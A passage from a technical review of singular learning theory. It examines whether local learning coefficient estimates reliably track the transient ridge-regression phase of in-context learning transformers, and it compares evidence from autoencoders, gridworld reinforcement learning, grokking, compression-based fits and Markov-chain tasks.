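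The evidence supports the claim that, near the ridge solution, these networks' predictions approximate those of ridge regression on typical sequences. Nobody has shown which algorithm the networks use internally at that stage. The free energy account can be applied without identifying the algorithm, but it requires the LLC and loss of the parameters that the network approaches, which could differ from those of an exact ridge solution.

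### Why the switch stops at high task diversity

Carroll and colleagues first consider whether networks above the threshold never leave ridge regression because they are too small to memorize so many tasks. Storage is probably not the limit, since 362 tasks amount to only 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million parameters. The network must also compare the context with every stored task, which is harder. But networks with a sixteenth of the parameters have only a slightly lower threshold, which suggests that size is not the main limit.

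Network size does have some effect. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers that process each position separately, the networks memorized at higher task diversities. They model wider networks as having a weaker bias toward simple solutions. Unlike a lack of capacity, a stronger bias toward simple solutions would still allow a small network to memorize eventually.

Too little training is a second possible explanation. The turning points near the threshold come early in the run, which is evidence against this, but Wurgaft and colleagues found direct support for it in their urn task. They trained networks on 256 and 512 urns for 2 million and 10 million steps, compared with 100,000 in their other runs, and gradually lowered the learning rate. Both networks eventually switched to memorizing. At high task diversity, networks also kept moving slowly toward memorization, contrary to the claim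 by Raventós and colleagues that longer training brings them closer to the general solution.

Their formula explains how a delay can look like a threshold. The preference for memorizing after $N$ training steps is

$$a N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the loss gap, $C$ is the extra cost of complexity, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The switch comes when this reaches zero, at

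$$N^* = \left(\frac{C}{a\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, halving the loss gap quadruples the time until the switch. If the switch is due after several million steps, a run of 150,000 steps ends before it happens, and the generalization appears permanent. Nobody has trained the regression networks long enough to find out whether this happens in them.

A third possibility is that the networks lose their ability to change during the general decline in the LLC. In the smaller network of Hoogland and colleagues, many internal weights collapsed during that decline. If the same happens here, a network that has not begun to memorize by then might be less able to do so afterwards. The only evidence for this is that the threshold falls roughly where the turning points, which come later as $M$ increases, reach the decline.

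Turnbull and Simon argue that the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger sample looks more like a normal distribution. They trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks, adjusted to have the same mean and covariance. The sets differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. The transformers first approached ridge regression on all three sets. Those trained on an ordinary random sample of tasks then began to memorize. Those trained with the fourth cumulant reduced to 30% of its usual size began later, and those trained with it removed stayed near ridge regression for the whole run.

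This is hard to explain with the loss gap and the number of stored vectors alone. All three sets contain 256 tasks, and a network that has memorized a set can still identify the right task after a few examples, so memorizing should help by a similar amount in each case. The LLC of the memorizing solution might differ between the sets, but no one has measured it. Turnbull and Simon's explanation depends on what a network can learn next from its current solution. Near ridge regression, the network first improves by learning the simplest deviations of the tasks from a normal distribution. These deviations shrink as $M$ grows, so the network may have little to guide it toward memorization even when the final benefit is large.

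Finally, Carroll and colleagues suggest that gradient training departs from Bayesian inference at this point. The size of the loss gap makes this more plausible, because a training run, unlike a posterior, has to find a path to the memorizing solution. The free energy formula includes only the properties of the two solutions, so it cannot predict a threshold that depends on the path between them.

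## How far the estimates depend on the sampler's settings

An LLC estimate can rise because the network has changed or because the sampler responds differently to the new checkpoint. The spikes near the turning point come from short chains run with a single set of settings, so interpreting them requires knowing how large a spike the sampler could produce by itself.

### Whether the chains had settled

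Carroll and colleagues examined the chains at 25 checkpoints from several runs and stages of training. They measured convergence mainly by the drift that remains after burn-in, which is the mean of the last half of a chain minus the mean of its first tenth, as a percentage of the overall mean. The drift was below 1% at 16 of the 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22.

Carroll and colleagues also used the Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the same two means but measures the difference relative to the sampling noise. Values between −2 and 2 usually count as acceptable, and the values for most of the chains fell well outside that range. They disregarded these results, arguing that the samples cluster so tightly that even a trivial trend produces an extreme value.

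The two results are compatible if the chains were still moving, but slowly. But a slow chain can be far from its final value in a network with many nearly flat directions. Suppose that well-explored directions contribute 98 to an estimate, and that another 1,000 quadratic directions have curvature 0.001. Under the published settings, those 1,000 directions add a total of about 2.4 during the recorded steps. Their contribution grows by about 0.8 between the two stretches that the drift measure compares, so the drift is 0.8% of the excess loss and the chain passes. If the chain ran until it converged, the same directions would add 375, and the estimate would be about 470 instead of 100. A small drift therefore shows only that a slightly longer chain would give nearly the same number.

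Carroll and colleagues also used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is a weak test here because all eight chains start at the same checkpoint, so they will agree if they have all explored equally little.

The loss traces most clearly failed to level off at the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks, which supply the LLC of the memorizing solution. If those traces were still climbing, as they usually are when a chain stops too early, longer chains would raise the memorizing LLC at low $M$ and move its crossing with the ridge value to a smaller $M$. A small shift would still fit the account, since the new-task loss already dips partway toward ridge at $M = 6$ and 8. A large shift would make the memorizing solution more complex than ridge even in runs where networks go straight to memorizing, and the account would no longer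 explain those runs.

### How far the chains travel

The main study's chains reach a spread of about 0.45 in flat directions because they take 4,000 steps, each adding a variance of 0.00005. The localization term reduces this spread by less than a tenth of a percent. Over several million steps, the spread would grow to $1/\sqrt{\gamma} = 10$, where the localization term would hold it.

In the earlier study by Hoogland and colleagues, where $\gamma$ is about 67, localization limits the spread to $1/\sqrt{67}$, or about 0.12.

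The two published curves therefore reflect the loss at different scales. A direction with curvature 0.14 adds about 0.25 to an estimate in the main study and about 0.06 in the earlier one. The difference is greater where the loss is not quadratic. The variance in a flat direction is about 13 times as large in the main study as in the earlier one, so a small quartic term would raise the average loss nearly 180 times as much. A feature that appears in only one curve may be due to this difference in scale.

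Dividing an LLC estimate by $n\beta$ gives the average rise in loss along the chain, which shows how much the sampler damages the network. In the main study, every 30 units of LLC correspond to a rise of 1. For the earlier network, the LLC estimate peaked at step 40,000, when training had reduced the loss to about 1.9. If the estimate started near zero, its peak was about 170, which at $n\beta \approx 67$ means an average rise of about 2.5. The sampled networks would then have an average loss of roughly 4.4, no better than a network that always predicts zero, which has a loss of just over 4 on that task.

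A large rise in the loss doesn't necessarily invalidate the estimate. Each fully constrained direction raises the loss by only 0.0075 at this $n\beta$, so 340 of them would produce the whole rise. But this explanation assumes the loss is still quadratic that far from the checkpoint, where the network no longer performs its task.

Fixed sampler settings make the procedure the same at every checkpoint, but the relative size of the disturbance still depends on the size of the weights. If the weights grow during training, a displacement of 0.45 is a smaller relative change late in the run than early on, so the sampler may disturb the later network less even if the solution is the same. In the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues measured curvature over training both with a fixed unit for each group of weights and with a unit that followed the current size of the weights.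 The median rank correlation between a component's two curves was only 0.60.

### Checkpoints on a slope

The estimator compares the sampled loss with the loss at the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum, the chain can move downhill, which lowers the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the extreme case of a loss with a slope but no curvature.

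Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the checkpoint and $x$ the displacement from it. The localized posterior is then proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta\, g^\top x - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\Big).$$

Completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution centred at $-(n\beta/\gamma)\,g$. The average change in loss is $g^\top x$ at that centre, or $-n\beta\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the estimate:

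$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

For a gradient of length 0.01 and the settings of the main study, this is $-(900 \times 0.0001)/0.01 = -9$.

That value assumes that the chain has reached equilibrium, which would take several million steps, since its centre moves on a time scale of $2/(\eta\gamma)$, or four million steps. A chain of 4,000 steps has barely begun to slide. Each step moves it downhill by $\eta\, n\beta\, g/2$, so after $t$ steps the effect on the estimate is

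$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2\,\eta\, t}{2}.$$

The recorded steps run from 2,500 to 4,000 and average 3,250. The bias is therefore about $-900 \times 0.0001 \times 0.00005 \times 3{,}250/2 \approx -0.007$, more than a thousand times smaller than the equilibrium value.

Short chains thus miss many flat directions, but they also limit the bias from gentle slopes. Carroll and colleagues credit the stability of their estimates to careful calibration, particularly of the localization strength. With $\gamma = 0.01$, however, the stability must come mainly from stopping the chains early. The bias from a pure slope grows with the square of the gradient, so under their settings it would be about −0.7 for a gradient of length 0.1 and −73 for a gradient of length 1. Hoogland and colleagues use a very different $\gamma$, but their settings give nearly the same biases, −0.67 and −67.

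Steep, curved directions are a more likely source of trouble, because the chain has time to reach the bottom of them. Ji and colleagues derive the result for a single direction with loss $\frac12(u-b)^2$ and a checkpoint at $u = 0$. When $\gamma$ is negligible, it simplifies to

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac12 - n\beta\,\frac{b^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the correct LLC. In the second, $b^2/2$ is the height of the checkpoint above the bottom of the valley. At $n\beta = 30$, a height of 0.017 is enough to cancel the contribution of one fully constrained direction.

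Even a small downhill drift by the sampling chain can create a false rise in the estimate at the turning point. If a chain can lower the loss by 0.1 in steep directions, its estimate is 3 too low. Once training reaches the bottom of the valley, this deficit disappears and the estimate rises, even if the number of constrained directions has stayed the same.

Some practical evidence suggests that estimates away from minima are still useful. Lau and colleagues recovered the right values at parameters found by ordinary training, which are rarely exact minima, and Chen and colleagues got sensible curves throughout training in their small networks. Hoogland and colleagues still call it surprising that the method works far from any minimum. They speculate that it may return the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the checkpoint, but leave this as an open problem.

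### An estimator based on variance

We don't need the reference loss at the checkpoint if we measure how much the sampled loss varies instead of how much it rises. Near a minimum with multiplicity 1, the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/n\beta$ and variance $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$. The usual estimator multiplies the mean by $n\beta$. Toru Imai proposed multiplying the variance by $(n\beta)^2$ instead, and proved that the result converges to the learning coefficient under the assumptions of Watanabe's theory.

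Cai adapts this idea to training checkpoints. The variance does not depend on the loss at the checkpoint, but it still depends on the slope. On a purely linear loss, the variance-based estimate is $+(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, which is the same size as the bias of the usual estimator but has the opposite sign. If a slope disappears during training, the usual estimate rises and the variance-based one falls, so a rise in both is hard to attribute to the slope.

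Each recorded loss comes from a random batch, so the measured variance includes noise from the choice of batch as well as the variance between parameter settings. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at the same parameters, estimates the noise from how much those losses differ, and subtracts it. The corrected estimator, called SIVE, is unbiased for the variance of the true loss along the path the chain took, whether or not the chain has converged. The proof requires evaluation batches that are not used to move the chain. Standard LLC estimation breaks this condition because it reuses the batches that supply the gradients.

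Cai added artificial noise to evaluations of two toy losses, $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$, which both have an LLC of 1/2. The uncorrected variance gave estimates of 6.8 and 6.7, while SIVE gave 0.58 and 0.43, close to the values expected at the chosen settings, about 0.55 and 0.42.

Cai then trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and estimated the variance along each run. The table compares four quantities from the same chains, averaged over the five networks. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

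| Quantity | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate, relative to the checkpoint's loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Same, relative to the lowest loss on the path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance without noise correction | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| SIVE | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The first row increases throughout, the second and third decrease throughout, and SIVE falls and then rises. The usual estimate is negative for the first eight epochs, when the networks are still far from a minimum. Whether complexity appears to rise between epochs 40 and 100 depends on the row, although all four rows come from the same samples.

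At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, even though Cai averaged 512 batches at each step of the chain. The noise shrank later in training, which hid the rise that SIVE detects. Cai repeated the measurement with four localization widths for each network, from half to four times the typical size of a weight. In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, SIVE fell between epochs 1 and 40 and rose between epochs 40 and 100. But its values varied greatly with the width, ranging at epoch 40 from 65 at the smallest width to 840 at the largest.

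The agreement across widths supports the direction of the change but not its interpretation. When Cai also subtracted the part of each sampled loss predicted by the slope at the checkpoint, the remaining variance rose after epoch 40 in only 3 of the 20 combinations. The late rise therefore depends on the slope, or on how the slope combines with the rest of the loss, and Cai does not present it as a rise in the LLC. SIVE also does not correct errors from the step size, noisy gradients or incomplete exploration. Nobody has yet tried SIVE on transient ridge, and the MNIST results come from a single small architecture.

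### What remains when the chain stays close

Ji and colleagues remove the slope by changing the loss. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, to compare a disturbed network's predictions with the checkpoint's. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum, because its divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value.

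They applied this to Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task at all 154 published checkpoints, treating each of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks separately. Ordinary SGLD was unsuitable because its samples either changed the model's predictions or reflected only the localization penalty.

They therefore set explicit limits on the disturbance, requiring among other conditions that the divergence stay below 0.02 and the change in accuracy below two percentage points. They then drew random displacements of various sizes and checked which ones met the conditions. Every draw passed in 88.5% of the cases they examined when the displacements were a tenth of the typical weight, but in only 18% when they were 0.4 times the typical weight. A sampler that moves weights by several times their size is well outside the region where these conditions hold.

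As long as the samples preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounts for almost all of the estimate. Ji and colleagues computed the Fisher information, which here is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at the checkpoint, and put its eigenvalues into the quadratic-bowl formula. At an $n\beta/\gamma$ of 10,000, measured in units of the typical weight, the median correction for non-quadratic behaviour was 0.032% of the estimate. In this range, the formula therefore gives practically the same number without a sampler.

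The curvatures also had no gap separating constrained directions from free ones. Over much of the range, the estimate grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$, and it never reached a plateau. In such a network, a statement such as "this component has an LLC of 50" would be meaningless without the sampler's settings, and a plateau with respect to step size shows only that the sampler is numerically stable at one scale.

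Ji and colleagues found that the long-range SGLD estimates instead rose and fell with the quartic term of the loss. The median partial rank correlation was 0.50 after controlling for the total curvature, the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The corresponding correlation with total curvature was −0.07. When a chain travels far, its estimate seems to depend mainly on how fast the loss grows at a distance, and that growth followed a trend shared by the whole model more than the role of any one component.

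If the same holds for the regression transformers, a spike could reflect a change in the loss far from the checkpoint rather than in the number of constrained directions near it. This is uncertain because Pythia-1B is several hundred times larger, and the Pythia study disturbed one component at a time on a different kind of task. But the main study's chains also move flat weights by around ten times their largest initial size, so they probably belong to the long-range case.

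### Why orderings may be more reliable

The free energy account depends on which of two solutions has the higher LLC, and by roughly how much, but not on the exact values. The tests described earlier suggest that the order of the estimates is fairly stable. In the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, the order hardly depended on the form of the loss, the batch size or the random seeds. On deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland's adaptive samplers could order pairs correctly even when the values were wrong.

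These tests cover random error and the definition of the loss, but not the distance the chain travels, which depends on $\gamma$, the step size and the number of steps. An error from that source can affect two solutions very differently, and there is a specific reason to expect this with memorization.

Suppose the memorizing network uses separate parameters for each task. Changing the parameters for one task then affects only that task's sequences, a fraction $1/M$ of the data. The curvature in those directions shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, while their number grows with $M$. In a short chain, a direction with little curvature adds to the estimate roughly in proportion to that curvature, so the two effects cancel and the estimate levels off as $M$ grows.

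The earlier toy calculation gave each stored task eight quadratic directions and the ridge solution an LLC of 100. If each of the eight directions has a curvature of 5 on its own task's sequences, the settings of the main study would give these results:

| Number of tasks $M$ | True LLC | Estimate from a 4,000-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 50 |
| 32 | 128 | 68 |
| 128 | 512 | 89 |

The memorizing solution's true LLC grows eightfold, but its estimate less than doubles and can never exceed about 98. If the ridge solution's directions are all steep, its estimate would be close to 100. The memorizing solution would then have the lower estimate at every $M$, although the true order reverses between 16 and 32 tasks.

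The curvature of 5 is arbitrary, and real networks probably share parameters between tasks. In the actual measurements, the memorizing estimate did cross the ridge value, so the effect cannot be as strong as in this example. Still, it could explain the unexpected plateau above $M = 32$, which Carroll and colleagues attribute instead to an incomplete approximation of dMMSE. If so, longer chains would make the plateau disappear, which their explanation does not predict. The true LLC of memorizing would also keep growing with $M$, as the theory predicts, and this would support the account.

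The ordering of estimates within a run is less reliable than the ordering between final checkpoints. Fully trained networks are probably close to minima, so the slope of the loss has little effect on their estimates. At the turning point, the network is in transition, and the slope, the size of the weights and the curvature may all be changing. The error in the estimates may therefore differ between checkpoints, and using the same settings at each one would not cancel it.

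### Checks for a rise at the turning point

Most of the possible errors are testable at a few checkpoints before, during and after the turning point. Before accepting that the LLC rose there, a reader should ask for the following:

- Estimates from chains 4 and 16 times as long. The values will probably increase, but the rise between checkpoints should remain. The longest version takes about 512,000 gradient steps per checkpoint, more than three times as many as a training run, so it is only practical for a handful of them.
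- Estimates at several values of $\gamma$ and $n\beta$, including some that keep the samples much closer to the checkpoint. A $\gamma$ of 500, for example, limits the spread in flat directions to about 0.045. Each result should come with the distance travelled relative to the size of the weights at that checkpoint.
- The sampled networks' predictions on new tasks, compared with those of ridge regression and dMMSE. If a chain that starts near ridge moves toward dMMSE, its estimate describes neither solution.
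- The length of the full gradient at each checkpoint, the lowest loss on each chain, and a noise-corrected variance estimate. A rise that appears in both the usual and the variance-based estimates is unlikely to come from a vanishing slope.
- A version of the estimate that replaces the loss with the average squared change in the network's predictions. As in the Pythia-1B study, this makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. If the rise disappears, the slope probably caused it.
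- The curvature spectrum before and after the rise. Ji and colleagues computed one for every component of a billion-parameter model at 154 checkpoints, so it should be affordable for a network with 2.65 million parameters. It would show whether the rise comes from newly constrained directions or from existing ones that became steeper.
- Estimates for the unlimited-task baseline on sequences from the same $M$ tasks, so that a difference between the two curves cannot come from the data.
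- Repeats with independent sampler noise and with several training runs. In the smaller network of Hoogland and colleagues, the difference between two independent estimates had a standard deviation of about 6, so a rise of less than about 12 there could easily have been chance. The main study needs its own figure, measured near the turning point.

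## Evidence from other tasks

Nobody knows the true LLCs of the ridge and memorizing solutions, so researchers cannot tell from the regression runs alone whether simpler, worse-fitting solutions generally come first. Other tasks help. In one, researchers can calculate the LLCs of the main competing solutions exactly. In others, they have more training runs or a clearer picture of what the network computes at each stage.

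### Polygons in a small autoencoder

The comparison between shifts in a posterior and shifts in training began with the polygon networks of Chen and colleagues. These are autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. Each input has six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, and the network squeezes them through two dimensions:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

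The matrix $W$ has one two-dimensional column for each input number, $b$ adds a bias to each output, and ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero. In a typical solution, the columns, drawn as arrows from the origin, point to the corners of a regular polygon. A five-sided solution represents five of the inputs and outputs zero for the sixth. A variant called $5^+$ also has five sides, but it always outputs the average value, $1/12$, for the sixth input. The six-sided solution represents all six inputs.

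| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-sided | 0.0687 | 7 |
| $5^+$ | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Six-sided | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Each of these LLCs is half the number of constrained directions in parameter space. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating the whole polygon does not change the loss, so the six-sided solution has 17 constrained directions and an LLC of 17/2. In the five-sided solution, the unused column and its bias can also vary freely, which removes three more directions and lowers the LLC by 3/2.

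Chen and colleagues did 30 training runs on 1,000 samples, starting each near a poor four-sided solution so that training would pass through several solutions in turn. Fewer than ten runs moved from one solution to another. In all of those, the loss fell in steps and the LLC estimate jumped at each step. In a second experiment, with 400 runs that started from posterior samples, low loss again went with high LLC.

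The sampler probably overestimated some of these jumps. At the most degenerate four-sided solutions, the estimates were negative because the chains escaped to a solution with lower loss. With the settings used for the training curves, a chain spreads by about 0.6 in a flat direction, while the columns of the solutions above are only 1.2 to 1.3 long. Chen and colleagues later repeated the estimates at known solutions, using smaller steps and excluding the chains that escaped. The new estimates for the five- and six-sided solutions were close to the exact values. The four-sided solutions have no exact values because the loss is not smooth there.

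Besides the missing move from five to six sides, training also differed from the posterior in that some runs moved from the five-sided solution to $5^+$. With Chen and colleagues' values for the loss, the LLC and the constant, $5^+$ becomes more probable than the plain five-sided solution only at about 1,600 samples. The training set had 1,000 samples, and at that size the plain solution is about 30 times more probable. By 1,600 samples, the six-sided solution is more probable than either by a factor of more than 100 million, so $5^+$ is not the most probable of the three at any sample size.

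Chen and colleagues count this move as having a Bayesian counterpart because they compare only the two solutions involved. By that standard, most of the moves they saw have one. They call the evidence inconclusive for two moves between four-sided solutions, because the predicted crossovers come at very small sample sizes, where the constants matter most. The autoencoder results support the predicted order of loss and complexity, but they also show that training can follow this order to a solution that the posterior would never concentrate on.

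### Policies in a gridworld

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its regret is the highest achievable expected reward minus the policy's expected reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLC for regret by replacing loss with regret. It also proves a free energy formula of the same form, where $n$ is the number of episodes instead of samples.

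Their test environment is an 11-by-11 grid on which a mouse must find a piece of cheese. Reaching it in $T$ moves earns a reward of $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor (unrelated to the localization strength) that gives shorter paths a higher reward. In the main experiment $\gamma$ is 0.98. The cheese lies in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The policy is a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

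Most runs went through three stages:

- In stage one the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- In stage two it heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on the way.
- In stage three it takes a shortest path to the cheese.

At each switch, regret dropped sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply. Over 25 runs with different random seeds, the estimate averaged 28 (standard deviation 6) in stage one, 126 (47) in stage two and 329 (85) in stage three. Using 25 seeds is an advantage over the regression study, which used one. The size of the weights grew steadily, so it does not explain the jumps. Within stage three the estimate declined gradually in every run, much as it did late in the regression runs.

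As in those runs, the sampler disturbs the networks a lot. It used an inverse temperature of 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means the sampled policies had 0.33 more regret on average. A perfect stage-two policy would have a regret of about 0.37, calculated from the layout of the grid, so the sampled policies have lost most of the advantage of stage three over stage two.

Rewards also have an upper limit, so a better policy can lose more reward when the sampler disturbs it. That alone could raise the estimate in later stages. Using the 23 runs in which they detected all three stages, Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the estimate was simply a linear function of regret, with a p-value of about 0.0001. Their test does not rule out a nonlinear effect of the same kind.

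The theory requires the first two stages to be local minima, which is also doubtful. Suppose the cheese is one cell to the right of the mouse. A stage-two policy never moves right, but giving that move even a tiny probability would raise the expected reward. Starting from stage two, a flexible enough network could therefore lower its regret in small steps. Learning may be slow there only because the policy almost never samples the moves it needs to learn. The ridge solution may also not be a local minimum at finite $M$.

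Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC on episodes with the cheese always in the corner, where stages two and three both have zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope at the switch, though it varied much more between runs. The estimate can therefore spike when performance on the data used to compute it does not change. This makes it harder to interpret the spikes in the regression runs as moves to a solution with a permanently higher LLC.

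The timing of the switches only partly fits the theory. Across 12 combinations of settings, the move from stage one to stage two came later when $\gamma$ was closer to 1. The formula predicts this, because slow paths are then penalized less and the regret gap is smaller. The move also came later when the cheese was in a random cell more often. Elliott and colleagues had expected this change to increase the incentive to leave stage one, which should make the move happen earlier unless the LLC gap also grows.

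### Grokking

The more complex solution is more general in the gridworld but less general in the regression task. In grokking, the model memorizes first and later learns the general solution, which is supposedly simpler.

If both solutions have the same training loss, the log-odds for the general one are

$$\Delta\lambda\,\log n - C,$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the LLC of the memorizing solution minus that of the general one, and $C$ collects the lower-order terms that favour memorizing. If $C$ is positive and large enough, memorizing comes first, and the switch comes at

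$$n = e^{C/\Delta\lambda}.$$

With an LLC gap of 20, a constant $C$ of 100 puts the switch at 148 samples, a constant of 200 at about 22,000 and a constant of 300 at 3.3 million. Anyone who observes a switch can choose a constant that fits it. Adding $C$ therefore makes grokking compatible with the theory, but the theory predicts the switch only if one can calculate $C$ without looking at the switch, as Chen and colleagues tried to do from the prior.

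Sample size is a further difficulty, because grokking experiments usually train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The posterior for that set does not change during training, so $n$ does not literally grow. Gradient descent may simply find the memorizing solution faster, which is a fact about the training path rather than the free energy of either solution.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. Grokking occurred in 168 of them. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition and compared the change in free energy with how long the transition took. The comparison was based on the Arrhenius equation from chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to its activation energy.

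The results provide little evidence about the order in which simple and complex solutions appear. Lakkapragada plots the changes in the LLC as a histogram but gives no average. The relation between free energy and waiting time was weak. The formula implies that the waiting time increases with the free energy before the switch minus the free energy after it, but the fitted line slopes downward. Lakkapragada still counts this as support. In the Arrhenius equation, the waiting time also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the experiment did not measure. In a repeat with 60 polygon networks, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

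The LLC estimates may also be unreliable. Lakkapragada checked the method separately by fitting polynomials, whose exact LLC is half the number of coefficients, and the estimates were too low. Lakkapragada's suggested explanation, that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, is wrong because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. A more likely cause is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so many coefficients barely affect the loss and the sampler misses them. The grokking estimates used a localization strength five times as high, so they may miss even more parameters with small effects.

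### Loss and compressed size

Wurgaft and colleagues test the tradeoff without the LLC. In their formula, described earlier, the weight on memorizing depends on the loss gap and on the complexity cost

$$C = \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta}\right),$$

where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the compressed sizes of the two predictors in bits. To get these sizes, they take the Python code for each predictor together with any stored data, such as the table of training tasks. They compress this bundle with four standard programs and keep the smallest result. They leave out the software library that both predictors call.

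The exponent $\beta$ is one of the formula's three fitted parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted all three separately for each of 72 settings, which varied in network width, context length and task dimension. For each setting, they used 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity for fitting and held out the remaining 20%.

The fit was close for both the fitted and the held-out combinations. In the classification task, the formula agreed on average with 92% of the networks' predictions, and in the urn task its average rank correlation with the network's output was 0.97. The weight on memorizing also correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of how close each network was to the memorizing predictor. This correlation is only partly independent evidence, because a formula that reproduces a network's predictions will usually get this distance right too.

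The held-out combinations come from the same grid as the fitted ones, and behaviour changes smoothly over most of that grid, so predicting them is mostly interpolation. The long urn runs were a harder test. The formula correctly predicted that the time to the switch would grow faster than the number of urns, but in the two longest runs the switch came later than predicted.

The results are also weaker evidence for compression than for the general form of the complexity penalty. The training tasks are random vectors, which hardly compress, so with many tasks the size of the memorizing predictor is roughly proportional to their number, and its penalty grows roughly as that number to the power $\beta$. Any complexity measure that grows with the number of tasks in this way would fit about equally well, and the LLC might be one.

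The formula would also be hard to tell apart from the free energy formula by timing alone. The free energy crossover depends on $n/\log n$, which near $n = 20{,}000$ grows like $n^{0.9}$. Wurgaft and colleagues use a power of the training time with a fitted exponent, so over a limited range their curve can resemble the free energy curve.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ ten-state chains. The number of chains corresponds to task diversity in regression.

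The network can use four strategies. It can predict each state according to how often it has appeared in the sequence, or according to how often it has followed the current state. Both strategies work on new chains, though the second is more accurate. The network can also identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities it memorized for that chain. It can identify the chain from single states or from pairs of neighbouring states, and using pairs fits the training data best of the four.

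All networks begin by counting single states. What follows depends on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Order of strategies after counting single states |
|---|---|
| Below a first threshold | Memorizing from single states, then gradually memorizing from pairs |
| Between two thresholds | Counting pairs, then memorizing from pairs |
| Above the second threshold | Counting pairs, with no later switch |

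The middle row corresponds to transient ridge. The order also fits a tradeoff between loss and complexity, since each later strategy has a lower training loss and seems to need a more complex mechanism. But Gibson and colleagues did not estimate the LLC or any other measure of overall complexity, so the ranking by complexity rests on intuition.

They have better evidence than the regression studies about how the network works internally. They removed connections between its parts one at a time and measured how the predictions changed. When the network counts pairs, the second attention layer looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. When it memorizes, the same layer pools information from the whole sequence to work out which chain produced it. In both cases the first attention layer looks at the preceding state. At least in this task, then, the general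 and memorizing solutions are distinct mechanisms that share a component, and the general solution is not just an unfinished version of the memorizing one.

Gibson and colleagues explain the two thresholds without a free energy. They attribute the first to a race between circuits that develop at different speeds, where the number of chains determines which one forms first. Above the first threshold, the time it takes to start counting pairs does not depend on $K$. The free energy account predicts this too. Neither of the two counting strategies stores any chains, so the gaps in loss and LLC between them should hardly depend on $K$.

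The second threshold is harder to reconcile with that account. As $K$ approaches it from below, the time for which the network keeps counting pairs grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2},$$

where $K_2^*$ is the threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold makes the general solution last four times as long, and at the threshold the time becomes infinite. The free energy formula instead gives a finite crossover for every finite number of chains, as long as the memorizing solution exists and fits better. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above the threshold it does not exist, because the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. They infer this threshold from runs of finite length, however, and a delay that grows very steeply could look much the same.

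### What each study measured

| Study | LLC at a transient solution | LLC at the final solution | Change at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Estimated along each run | Estimated | Rises at some smaller $M$, unclear at larger $M$ |
| Chen and colleagues | Estimated along each run, exact for the five-sided solution | Estimated, exact for $5^+$ | Rises |
| Elliott and colleagues | Estimated in each stage | Estimated | Rises |
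| Lakkapragada | Estimated before grokking | Estimated after grokking | Histogram without an average |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Compressed size used instead |
| Gibson and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | No complexity measure |

These studies all measured the LLC during training as well as at the end. But the clearest result for transient ridge, the crossing of the two LLCs as $M$ grows, comes only from fully trained networks.

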